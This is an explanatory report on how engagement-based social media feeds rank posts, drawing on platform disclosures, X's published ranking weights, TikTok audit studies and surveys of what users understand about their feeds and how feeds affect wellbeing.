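# What social media users know about engagement-based feeds and their effects on wellbeing

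## How a feed ranked by engagement works, and what a user can know about it

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts an app shows when someone opens it. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and LinkedIn, software picks most of the posts and sets their order separately for each person. It does this mainly by predicting engagement, which is anything a person does with a post that the platform can record, such as liking it, commenting on it, sharing it, clicking a link in it or looking at it for a while. Each recorded action is an engagement signal, and a feed ordered by predictions of these signals is an engagement-based feed.

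Because the predictions are based on past behaviour, how a person responds to posts affects which posts they see later. Users who know this could in principle shape their feed deliberately, but others may be shaping theirs without meaning to, perhaps towards posts that make them feel worse. Researchers in communication, psychology and computer science have studied how much users know about this process, how feeds and likes affect mood, and whether people who understand the system fare better.

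### From time order to ranking

In the 2000s, feeds showed posts from the accounts a user had chosen to follow, newest first. Facebook moved away from this early. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a long essay for general readers, describes EdgeRank, the formula Facebook used in 2010. EdgeRank combined a score for how close the user was to the poster, a weight for the type of item (photos above plain text, for example) and the item's age. Engineers set those numbers by hand, but machine learning soon replaced this method. Twitter, now X, introduced a ranked feed in 2016, as did Instagram that June. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched in 2016, based its main page almost entirely on prediction, with little regard to whom a person follows.

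Instagram said it moved away from a time-ordered feed because people were missing 70 percent of their feeds (Owen, 2016). This reason has some merit, since a time-ordered feed also leaves most posts unseen and puts a close friend's news from the morning below whatever other accounts posted in the last hour. But the company's evidence that the new order was better was that people in its trial liked and commented more, and a ranking by predicted likes and comments could raise those numbers whether or not anyone was happier with it.

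Companies want advertising income and users who keep coming back. According to the Knight essay, these aims don't help software choose between two posts at a given moment, whereas likes, comments and seconds of viewing are recorded for every post. Companies therefore use engagement as a proxy for their larger aims. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those figures represent the attention they sell to advertisers.

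### The steps of ranking

Platforms differ in the details of how they rank posts, but accounts of the process agree on the order of the steps. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs that order from company posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents, and later company disclosures fit its description well.

The system first gathers all the posts it could show a user, removes those that break the platform's rules, and uses a quick, rough model to cut the rest to a manageable number. On Facebook that number is about 500, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026. These posts come from friends, pages and groups that the user has chosen. A second system, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, adds posts from accounts the user may not follow.

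For every candidate post, the system then predicts how likely this person is to take each of many actions. Meta reports that Facebook uses over 100 prediction models for this. The models base these predictions on the person's past behavior, on users who have behaved similarly, and on posts that have drawn similar responses. LinkedIn engineers Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe one such model in unusual detail in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*. The model takes in up to 1,000 of the posts a member was shown most recently, along with how the member responded to each, and predicts the member's response to each new candidate. One of those responses is a "long dwell", which means staying on a post beyond a set time, whether or not the member presses anything.

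Next the system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results into one score per post, and sorts the posts from highest to lowest. It then adjusts the order. Most platforms, for instance, push down consecutive posts from the same author so that one friend doesn't fill the screen. As the person scrolls, the platform records what they do with each post and uses those records in the next round of predictions. LinkedIn updates its ranking models every day with the latest interactions.

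The weighting step fits in one line:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} w_a \, P(a) \; + \; w_t \, E(t)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the predicted chance that the person will take action $a$ (such as a like or a comment) if the post appears, and $w_a$ is the weight that the company gives that action. $E(t)$ is the number of seconds the system expects the person to spend on the post, and $w_t$ is the weight of one second. A TikTok document leaked to the *New York Times* in 2021 contained a formula of this form, with terms for liking, commenting, playing a video at all, and expected playing time. *What Makes TikTok Tick* interprets the weights as the value that the company puts on each kind of activity. Gizmodo noted that the document called the equation "highly simplified". Instagram's ranking follows the same rule. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card*, a post ranks higher when an action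 is more likely and has a greater weight.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, the system gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 10, and a second of viewing 0.02. It has to place two posts, a friend's photo and a provocative post on a subject the user cares about.

| Post | Like | Comment | Viewing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 | 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 | 0.02 × 5 s = 0.10 | 0.30 |
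| Provocative post | 1 × 0.04 = 0.04 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 | 0.02 × 20 s = 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Similar post, after the user comments | 1 × 0.04 = 0.04 | 10 × 0.08 = 0.80 | 0.02 × 20 s = 0.40 | 1.24 |

The user is more than twice as likely to like the photo, but the provocative post scores three times as high, so it goes on top. The user reads it, gets annoyed and writes a comment to object. The formula treats the objection like any other comment, so the predicted chance of a comment on similar posts rises from 0.05 to 0.08, and the next such post scores 1.24. The user will now see more of these posts despite liking them no more than before.

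Everything here depends on the weights. If only likes counted, the photo would win by 0.10 to 0.04. Platforms can also use negative weights for signs of dislike. Suppose that pressing "not interested" has a weight of −20, and that the user presses it on such posts until the predicted chance of doing so reaches 0.05. That takes 1.00 off the score of 1.24 and leaves 0.24, a little below the photo. (Real chances tend to be smaller than these. The Knight essay put the likelihood that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1 percent on most platforms, and a little over 5 percent on TikTok.)

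In 2018 Facebook adopted a feed-ranking score called "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments and similar responses, with an extra multiplier for closeness to the poster. Facebook said it wanted to show people more from friends and family and less from brands and media. According to the Knight essay's reconstruction from leaked documents, posts that provoked outrage and division gained reach instead.

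Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the posts from accounts each user followed with the "For You" feed, which the ranking system fills. The system was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they conflicted with the user's values. The researchers think this happens because people reply to posts that anger them and the ranking gives replies heavy weight. This explanation fits the data, but comparing two feeds can't show whether an angry reply changes which posts a user sees later.

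### How much of this is open to users

Users can learn a good deal about which actions count from Meta's pages, which list dozens of signals. These include the number of seconds a user spent on status updates in the past 14 days and how often the user scrolled quickly past a given friend's posts in the past seven. A person who never presses a button still supplies signals, and Meta notes that for people who don't use the "Like" button, time spent reading may be more useful to predict. By the Knight essay's estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of over half a million videos.

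The weights are harder to find. Meta groups its prediction models by how heavily it relies on them, but lists them alphabetically within each group. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Twitter was the first major platform to publish its formula for engagement, in 2023. X went further in August 2026 and released its ranking code with the weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. In that code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and each second of viewing 0.004, according to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

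Even published weights are easy to misread. According to the blog post, the formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take an action, such as reporting the post, and doesn't count reports or likes that have already happened. Rare actions need large weights to make any difference to the total. After the release, a false claim spread that one report to the moderators cancels out 468 likes, based on the weights of −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like. "A reply is worth ten likes" is also a poor guide to what one reply will do.

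The weights also change. In *X AI Algorithm Update*, a thread posted on X in early December 2026, Mick put the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 for "not interested" in August. Both readings come from individuals who used AI tools to go through the code, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general picture. A user who knew the August weights would have been out of date by December, although the structure of the formula had not changed.

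Even a full list of weights wouldn't fully explain how a feed is ranked. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) observe in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* that open code still depends on closed models for its predictions and on an inventory of candidate posts that outsiders rarely get to see in full. X's 2026 release narrows this gap by letting outsiders run the ranker themselves, but *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, doubts that releasing part of the code brings much clarity. Ordinary users can find out that a system ranks their feed, which kinds of action it uses and, for most of those actions, whether they will bring more or less of something, but they can't work out why a particular post appeared where it did.

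### Awareness, knowledge and effects

What a user might grasp of all this comes in separate pieces, and research findings make little sense if the pieces run together.

Algorithm awareness is knowing that an automated system selects and orders the posts in one's feed. A person without it may think the feed simply lists everything their friends post, and may assume that a friend who doesn't appear there isn't posting.

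Algorithm knowledge is knowing which actions and data the system uses, and in what direction they change the feed. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) compares this to using a refrigerator, whose controls people can work without understanding the cooling cycle, provided they can tell what turning the dial will do. For a feed, the equivalent is being able to answer questions such as "if I comment on this to say it's wrong, will I get more of it or less?" People who lack a reliable answer tend to form their own informal explanations, which researchers call folk theories. A folk theory may be correct, and many are partly correct.

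Effect awareness here means a user's knowledge of how their social media use, the feedback they get and the posts they see affect how they feel. Because this is knowledge about oneself, a description of a ranking system cannot supply it, and a user could get it wrong in the same ways that people misjudge what makes them happy.

A person may know that their feed is ranked, how the ranking works, or how the feed affects their mood without knowing the other two. The user in the worked example may know that "the algorithm" picks the posts, and often complain about it, while believing that an angry comment makes the system show fewer posts of that kind. Someone else may have noticed that half an hour of scrolling reliably leaves them low, and still assume that the feed shows the newest posts first. A marketer may know exactly which actions lift a post and never have considered how an evening of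 reading such posts affects their own mood. A person can even know something about how the ranking works without realizing that the whole feed is ranked. For example, they may learn that lingering on dog videos brings more dog videos, and still think that everything else in the feed arrives unsorted.

Researchers often use a broader term, algorithm literacy, for awareness and knowledge of the system together with the ability to judge it critically and act on that judgement. The idea is useful, but a single literacy score can hide which part a person lacks, and that matters when asking whether understanding helps. Knowing only that a feed is ranked doesn't tell a user what to do about it. Knowing which signals the ranking uses gives them a way to change the feed, and knowing how the feed affects them gives them a reason to. It is possible that neither does much good without the other.

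### What the studies mean by wellbeing

Researchers who study social media measure wellbeing in several ways. Some studies measure momentary mood by asking people how happy, sad or angry they feel right now. Others measure life satisfaction, a person's judgement of their life as a whole. Still others use standard questionnaires to count symptoms, most often of anxiety, depression or loneliness.

One of these measures can change without the others. An unpleasant feed might sour someone's evening and leave their satisfaction with life unchanged, so we can infer little about one measure from a finding about another without further evidence. In an experiment with 1,256 X users over ten days before the 2024 US presidential election, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds. Participants who saw fewer posts with anti-democratic content reported feeling less anger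 and sadness for a time. This result concerns momentary emotion and doesn't show whether those people were more content with their lives or less likely to be depressed.

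## How much a person's own likes, comments and viewing change their feed

Judging whether users understand their feeds requires knowing how feeds respond to what users do, which is hard to establish. The evidence comes from what platforms publish, from test accounts that researchers control, and from histories that real users download and share.

Platforms' documents and code list which user actions affect a feed and, on X, the weight of each, but they do not show how much one more like will change a particular person's feed.

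Researchers can run two new test accounts side by side that differ in a single habit, such as liking cooking videos, and look for a lasting difference between the two feeds. But test accounts have no history and simpler interests than any person, and platforms try to detect them. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, reran several older studies in January and February 2025. TikTok banned five of their accounts during the work and another 15 afterwards. When the researchers asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts, the viewing histories were almost exact, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts that people used only through TikTok's website had the same gap, while likes and follows from the phone app showed up as expected. Several test-account studies use the website, so a researcher might conclude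 that likes have little effect when in fact TikTok never registered them.

The third source relies on European data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a platform holds about them. Savvas Zannettou and colleagues built a system through which TikTok users could donate their data. They rightly argue in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) that bots lack the authenticity and diversity of real users. But real users don't change one habit at a time, so if people who like a lot of videos have more personalized feeds, their likes may have shaped the feeds, or a well-matched feed may have given them more to like.

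### What X has published

Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists several of the weights that Twitter released in 2023. X later rebuilt the system. In January 2026 it published a ranker that, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, replaces hand-designed features with a neural network adapted from the language model Grok-1. A trained model that outsiders can run followed in May (xAI, *X Algorithm*, 2026). The working weights were released on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The August figures below come from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's post that reproduces the full list.

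| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Click on a profile | 12 | 0 |
| Each second of viewing | none | 0.004 |

Between the 2023 and 2026 versions, the weight of a reply fell from 27 times that of a like to ten times. Profile clicks went from one of the most valuable actions to having no weight, although the two entries aren't quite equivalent because the 2023 version counted only what Twitter called a "good" click. The 2023 version also gave a weight of 75 to a reply that the post's author then answered, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. The closest equivalent in the 2026 code adds 15 to the reply weight when the viewer and the author follow each other.

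The other big change is that viewing time now counts toward a post's score. In 2023 it did not, and the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed its absence on the grounds that people stare at trashy posts they would never choose to share. In 2026, about six seconds of expected viewing add 0.025 to the score, the same as a 5 percent chance of a like. Matching a certain like would take 125 seconds, but likes are never certain.

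A person's past likes and pauses are used to make the predictions, before the weights are applied, and the weights don't show how much any of this behavior affects those predictions. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X finds candidate posts using both a lasting profile of the user and their recent interactions, so a change of habits should change the pool of posts. The change may not be immediate, because X can reuse posts it has already scored if someone refreshes within three minutes. A user who likes something, refreshes that soon and sees no difference has learned very little about whether the like had an effect.

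### How much of a feed follows from past behaviour

Most outside researchers who have tried to measure how much people's own activity changes their feeds have studied TikTok. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) examined how many of the videos in a person's feed they could trace to that person's earlier activity. Of the 347 users who donated their histories, they kept the 220 with at least 1,000 recommended videos and used the first 1,000 from each.

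Researchers counted a video as personalized if it passed any of seven tests, such as coming from a creator who had appeared in the user's previous 50 videos, or sharing a hashtag with one of those 50 that the user had liked or watched to the end. A little over half of the videos passed. Some would have passed by chance, since popular hashtags turn up everywhere, so the researchers shuffled videos between users and ran the tests again. About 20 percent still passed. Subtracting that leaves roughly 30 percent, so the paper puts the share attributable to past behaviour at 30 to 50 percent. Bots that watched, skipped, liked and followed by fixed or random rules, with no interests of their own, scored 31 percent.

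I would not lean hard on either end of that range.

Hashtags are a crude guide to what a video is about. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two videos tagged #reddye, one about hair and the other about food colouring. A feed can also suit someone closely without repeating any hashtags. The histories are also about four years old.

Vombatkere and colleagues also compared the users with the most personalized feeds to those with the least. The first group had liked 14 percent of their videos and the second 3 percent. Accounts the user followed supplied 30 percent of the videos in the first group and 2 percent in the second. Viewing differed much less, with the first group watching 93 percent of the average video and the second 84 percent. The researchers concluded that liking and following drive personalization more than watching does.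 But likes and follows also helped determine whether a video counted as personalized, so users who liked more videos would tend to score higher even if TikTok ignored their likes.

### How quickly feeds respond

In test-account studies, the feed usually changes within a few hundred videos. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, programmed bots to rewatch every video on their assigned interest, like it and follow its creator. TikTok began to show more videos on the interest after an average of 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food, and 93 for bots assigned both.

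Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 TikTok accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account searched for its topic, watched, liked and bookmarked at least 25 matching videos, waited a day and then spent up to an hour a day on the "For You" page. In accounts that started with both cooking and a contested topic, videos matching their interests quickly rose to around 70 percent of the feed.

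| Study | What the users or accounts did | Share of videos that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Vombatkere and colleagues | Ordinary use by real people | 30–50% |
| Mosnar and colleagues | Watched matching videos for longer, or liked them | about 36% |
| Baumann and colleagues | Rewatched, liked and followed | 52–67% |
| Pecher and colleagues | Watched in full, liked and bookmarked | about 70–80% at the peak |

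The share of matching videos is larger where accounts sent several signals at once, but the methods for identifying matches also differed. Mosnar and colleagues used a list of hashtags, while the two studies with the highest shares used a language model to judge each video. Another audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), reports a share between these. After a search and 25 watched videos, 89 of the next 200 videos (44.5 percent) were on topic for accounts focused on cooking or sports betting. These accounts kept watching matching videos and skipped the rest.

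A feed can adapt over a hundred videos without visibly responding to the user's last tap. Masood and colleagues studied 68 TikTok users and 2.65 million donated video views, using a model that compares the content of videos instead of their hashtags. They found that recommendations did not reflect actions the user had just taken. Someone who likes a video about sourdough and sees another two swipes later is probably seeing the result of older habits, or a coincidence.

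Evidence from Instagram is thinner. For *Forced Feed* (2026), volunteers for Cybersmile, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, opened eight new accounts, half of them posing as 15-year-olds, and scrolled TikTok and Instagram Reels for 45 minutes a day over three days. They never liked or commented, but they replayed any harmful video two or three times. On the adult accounts, 3–34 percent of posts were harmful on the first day and 5–38 percent on the third. On the child accounts, the range rose from 0–12 percent to 1–18 percent. Cybersmile summarized this as more than one in three posts on adult accounts being harmful by day three, but that figure is the top of the adult range. The increase fits the idea that replaying a video brings more like it, but no comparison account skipped harmful videos, so we can't say how much of the increase came from the replays.

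### Watching, liking and following

Audits of TikTok from before 2025 generally found that following accounts changed the feed most, and that watching and liking had about the same effect. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated the work, watching had the strongest effect, then following, and likes mattered only when an account used them consistently for the same interests.

Watching part of a video had little effect on the feed, and playing it twice had only slightly more. Accounts that played matching videos four times saw clearly more of them. In accounts that liked matching videos, the share of such videos fell at first, then rose sharply after about 1,000 videos and overtook the share in accounts that only watched.

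The safest conclusion is that viewing alone is enough to change a feed, while it is unsettled whether liking a video has more effect than watching it for a long time. The researchers suggest something like a system that explores first and rewards likes later. But the accounts that liked videos also watched every video in full, as their comparison accounts did. If TikTok's website failed to register the likes, TikTok recorded the same behavior from both kinds of account, and the dip and the surge were noise. The differences behind the ranking were also small, at one or two percentage points of similarity between feeds, and a measure based on the popularity of the recommended videos gave different results.

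Recommendations that get more explicit approval can get less viewing time. *CLEAR* (2026) compared Instagram Reels recommendations that the system could tie to one of a viewer's inferred interests with its other recommendations. Those tied to an interest received more explicit positive feedback, but people spent 10 percent less time on them and skipped them slightly more often.

Searching may signal a person's interests more clearly than likes, comments or viewing. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers trained accounts by searching for partisan sources such as Fox News. Among the left-leaning accounts, 45 percent of recommended videos leaned left and 5 percent right; among the right-leaning ones, 41 percent leaned right and 6 percent left. The researchers credit the searches, which show an interest more explicitly than pausing on a video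 does. Their figures exclude the three of 20 accounts that did not meet the standard for successful training, so the typical effect is probably somewhat weaker.

### Commenting in anger

None of these test-account studies had accounts post comments, so nobody has used this method to directly compare the effects of angry and approving comments. The best available evidence is X's list of weights, which, like the formula in the earlier worked example, has a single weight for replies, whatever their tone. The objector's feelings would lower the score only through other predictions, such as a smaller chance of a like or a greater chance of muting the author.

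X has written code that might separate the two. According to Mick, it can label posts that fish for replies and then stop counting their predicted replies towards their rank. Mick could not confirm that the last setting needed for this was turned on in early December 2026. Another rule would lower the scores of strangers' posts that get many reposts for each like, a pattern X calls "negativity", but X has left it switched off.

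### What a user's actions do not explain

Part of every feed is exploration, meaning posts the system shows to find out whether a person might like something new. In the audit by Pecher and colleagues, the share of matching videos on TikTok seemed to stop rising at about 80 percent. On the accounts that followed US politics, it also fell to about 20 percent towards the end of the third and sixth days, then recovered. X's code can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. An odd post may therefore not result from anything the user did.

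Adverts take up much of the rest of the feed. Mosnar and colleagues found that about one in four TikTok videos was an advert and about one in 20 was a livestream. Users can affect how many adverts they see, though probably not in the way they would want. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) found that accounts that liked and shared were shown adverts at a substantially higher rate. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) found that adverts on YouTube Shorts began to appear at every fifth video once an account watched whatever it was shown.

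Other people's tastes matter most at the start, when the platform knows almost nothing about a new user. In Cybersmile's study, the quickest exposure to harmful content came after 16 seconds on an adult account, too soon for the volunteer's behaviour to have had much influence. Other people's tastes seem to matter less later. Masood and colleagues found that feeds became more individual over time and did not drift towards trending videos.

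How much a feed changes also depends on the topic. Pecher and colleagues assigned eight accounts each to US politics, the flat-earth theory, vaccines and climate change, and had all of them also watch any cooking videos that came up. Over 15 days, the politics accounts received 5,117 videos on their topic, the flat-earth accounts 735, the vaccine accounts 126 and the climate accounts six. Cooking videos filled much of the feeds, although none of these accounts had searched for them. The researchers doubt that popularity alone explains the gap, because hashtags about vaccines are about as popular as those about US politics. Baumann and colleagues found a smaller gap between two harmless topics, gaming and food. Their bots treated both alike, but after the feed had adapted, about 49 percent of recommendations were gaming and 18 percent food.

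Chance also affects what people see in their feeds. When Mosnar and colleagues ran two new accounts that did exactly the same things from the same country, the hashtags in the two feeds overlapped by only about 10 percent on average, compared with 35 percent in the older study they were repeating. Two friends who attribute every difference between their feeds to their habits will therefore overestimate how much those habits matter.

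## What users know and believe about how their feed is chosen

Social media users learn about their feed by watching it, and they fill the gaps with hearsay and guesses. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory compares two accounts to see what a like does. Researchers have studied what users know mostly by asking them, and the share who did not know how their feed is chosen has ranged from about a quarter to nearly two thirds, depending on whom they asked and how.

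### Forty Facebook users in 2013

Most later work starts from one small, old study. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, whom they picked to resemble the US population in age, gender, race and income. They did the work between April and November 2013, according to Social Science Space's account of a talk by team member Karrie Karahalios. The Facebook feed then drew on posts from friends and from pages the user followed, so users could easily think, wrongly, that it showed all of them.

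To find out who made that mistake, the researchers asked 40 participants to imagine that a friend had shared a public post and say whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five (62.5 percent) thought it would. When these participants missed a friend's post, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or not visiting often enough.

The researchers then used their tool, FeedVis, to show everyone what Facebook had been leaving out. One column showed everything the person's friends had posted over the past week or less, and the other showed only the posts that had reached the feed. Fifteen of the 25 were very surprised at how much longer the first column was, and one compared it to waking up in "the Matrix". Eleven of them were surprised to see posts from friends who they thought never posted or had left Facebook, and one had concluded from a friend's absence that the two weren't really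 close.

Nineteen participants, including some who had known about the filtering, were dissatisfied or angry, though much of that feeling faded within the session. Many of the hidden posts were birthday greetings and exchanges between other people, and 21 participants came to appreciate the filter after looking through them. When the researchers let them correct its choices, participants moved 43 percent of their friends to a different category (rarely, sometimes or mostly shown) but only 17 percent of the individual posts. They seem to have minded rarely seeing posts from a brother or close friend more than missing any particular post.

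Two to six months later the researchers emailed all the participants, and 30 replied. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with their feed as before the study, and six were less satisfied. Twenty-one had started trying to influence what they saw by switching to the time-ordered setting, liking posts more selectively, or visiting friends' pages to bring those friends back into the feed. Three used Facebook less, including a woman who felt that Facebook had lied to her and quit. Another participant reported feeling "less snubbed" when a post drew little response, knowing now that not everyone would have seen it.

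These answers suggest that awareness is mostly harmless and sometimes consoling, but the study had no comparison group, the ten who didn't reply may have felt differently, and satisfaction with a feed is much narrower than wellbeing. Participants had also seen posts from their own friends that their feeds had left out, which is far more vivid than reading a sentence on a help page.

### Larger surveys, 2016 to 2025

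Gran, Booth and Bucher (2021), in *Kjennskap til algoritmer* ("Knowledge of algorithms"), surveyed about 1,600 Norwegians in 2016 and again in 2018 on how familiar they were with the use of algorithms to present recommendations, adverts and content online. The share who reported no awareness fell from 58.2 to 40.6 percent. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in the share reporting low or some awareness, while the share reporting high or very high awareness rose only from 8.6 to 12.4 percent. The survey did not explain the change, but the researchers suspected publicity, since the EU's new data protection law and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data had both been in the news in the spring of 2018.

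Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works* found that 53 percent of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not, including 20 percent who said they did not understand it at all well. Fourteen percent thought ordinary users had a lot of control over the feed, and 28 percent thought they had none. Half of those who thought users had a lot of control had tried to influence their own feed, compared with 24 percent of those who thought users had none.

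The recent surveys cover more platforms. *Growing up online* (2025), by the consumer group Euroconsumers, surveyed 3,351 people aged 12 to 17 in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain. The Lisbon Council's *Attitudes Towards Social Media Algorithms* reports that survey's answers on feeds. It found that 42 percent did not notice that algorithms were shaping what they saw. Half valued algorithms for saving time and finding relevant content, 56 percent worried that platforms controlled their experience, and 68 percent wanted more control over their feeds. If the same teenagers answered each item, at least one in ten wanted more control over their feeds but had not noticed that algorithms shaped them.

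Teenagers may know that TikTok picks their videos but not think about it while watching, just as shoppers who know that supermarkets choose what to put at eye level rarely think about it in the aisle. The 42 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many teenagers are unaware of the algorithm.

In October 2025, Cybersmile had a polling company survey 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over. Forty percent said they did not understand how social media algorithms work, 36 percent felt in control of what they saw, and 69 percent wanted more insight into how the algorithms make decisions.

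Cybersmile also listed ways of changing one's feed and asked people which they knew of or had tried. Seventy-three percent picked watching or interacting more with certain content, which does work. Seventy-two percent picked clearing the cache, which probably changes little because it deletes temporary files from the phone, while the platform keeps the record of likes and viewing that the ranking uses.

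### Who knows more

Most of these surveys found differences by age and education. In Norway in 2018, 60 percent of people over 50 reported no awareness, compared with 27 percent of those aged 15 to 29 and 26 percent of those aged 30 to 49. The figure was 46 percent among people who had not gone beyond secondary school and 24 percent among those with a long university education. Pew found that 59 percent of Facebook users under 30 said they had a good understanding of why posts appeared, compared with 38 percent of those aged 50 and over. In *Algorithmic Knowledge Gaps*, Cotter and Reisdorf found that knowledge of how online search works was also associated with socioeconomic background in the United States. In *Being aware of algorithmic personalization*, Eder and Sehl surveyed 3,030 people in Germany, France and the UK about personalized news in January 2021 and found that awareness varied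 with age, gender and political interest.

The gender gap is harder to interpret. In Norway in 2018, 34 percent of men and 48 percent of women reported no awareness, and the gap had widened since 2016. Gran and colleagues point out that men may know more or may only claim more, since self-ratings partly measure confidence.

People who say they know more about algorithms do seem more likely to have an opinion about them. *To be or not to be algorithm aware* (Gran, Booth and Bucher, 2020) sorted Norwegians into six types: the unaware, the uncertain, the affirmative, the neutral, the sceptic and the critical. According to Grant's summary of the results, also titled *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware* (2021), people who reported more awareness held more definite views of algorithms, favourable or unfavourable, while those who reported little tended to answer that they were neutral or didn't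 know.

Differences by age and education may matter less among people who grew up with ranked feeds. Chung's *When knowing more means doing less* (2025) draws on a May 2025 survey of 348 Americans aged 18 to 25. Age, gender, income, education and ethnicity did not predict how much they knew about the algorithms behind their feeds. Conservatives and more frequent social media users knew somewhat less. Almost 40 percent said their secondary school had taught them little or nothing about these algorithms. However, demographic differences would be hard to detect in this group, because it spanned only eight years of age and nearly everyone had finished high school. Chung recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they were a little better educated than young American adults as a whole.

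### Why heavy users come out both ways

Chung's finding on frequent users contradicts earlier work. In the 2013 study, the 15 people who knew about the filtering opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, and the 25 who did not know opened it about seven times. Everyone who opened it more than 20 times a day knew. *Unpacking the effects of personality traits on algorithmic awareness* (Fang and Jin, 2022) reviews several other studies in which people who used a service more also understood it better.

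Chung suggests that people who have always had ranked feeds take them for granted, and that heavy users may have the "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency of people to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. That could be right, but Chung did not measure overconfidence.

A simpler possibility is that "use" covers different activities. All 15 people who knew about the filtering in 2013 posted at least occasionally, and they had noticed that some of their posts reached more friends than others. All seven participants who ran a Facebook page or group also knew, because Facebook gave them figures on how many people each post had reached. Those who knew and those who didn't had been on Facebook for similar lengths of time and had similar numbers of friends. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people learn little from exposure alone, and that they have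 to do something to the feed and look at the result. Someone who opens TikTok 30 times a day to watch videos but never posts gets little of that practice.

The age range of the samples may also contribute. In a group aged 18 to 64, the heaviest users are likely to be younger, and younger people tend to know more for other reasons, such as schooling or friends who talk about algorithms. Restricting a survey to people under 26 removes most of that overlap. The effect could also run the other way, with people who understand the feed deciding to use it less, as three of the Facebook users did. Chung surveyed people only once and can't tell. (The same survey linked greater knowledge to less willingness to correct misinformation, perhaps from resignation.)

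### Why the percentages do not make a trend

It is tempting to put these numbers in date order and conclude that the public has slowly caught on.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eslami and colleagues, 2013 | 40 US Facebook users | Thought every friend's post would appear | 62.5% |
| Gran and colleagues, 2016 | 1,558 Norwegians | Reported no awareness of algorithms | 58.2% |
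| Gran and colleagues, 2018 | 1,624 Norwegians | Reported no awareness of algorithms | 40.6% |
| Pew Research Center, 2018 | US adults on Facebook | Did not understand why certain posts appeared | 53% |
| Lisbon Council, 2025 | 3,351 people aged 12–17 in five countries | Did not notice algorithms shaping the feed | 42% |
| Cybersmile, 2025 | 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over | Did not understand how algorithms work | 40% |

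Only the two Norwegian figures are answers to the same question, and even those partly measure how well people know the word "algorithm". Gran and colleagues used the term deliberately to find out whether people were familiar with it, and they accept that some respondents may have known about algorithms from experience without knowing the term. A year of headlines about algorithms would lower the share of people reporting no awareness, even if nobody understood their feed any better.

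The other rows count people who lacked different kinds of knowledge. Someone who knows that Facebook filters posts, but not how, would count as aware in the 2013 study and as lacking understanding in Pew's. The Sarah question is also less informative now. Few TikTok users can think that it shows them everything their friends post, so nearly all of them are probably aware by the 2013 standard, including many who couldn't name one signal that the system uses.

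The results also depend on who takes part. Fang and Jin mention another study of Facebook's feed in which 73 percent of participants knew about the algorithm. The researchers had recruited them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay, and Fang and Jin think that such people are more skilled internet users than most. Elsewhere, Fang and Jin round two of the results above to 60 percent, and it is a coincidence that the share of Facebook users in Champaign who didn't know that the feed left posts out matches the share of Norwegians who reported low or no awareness in 2018.

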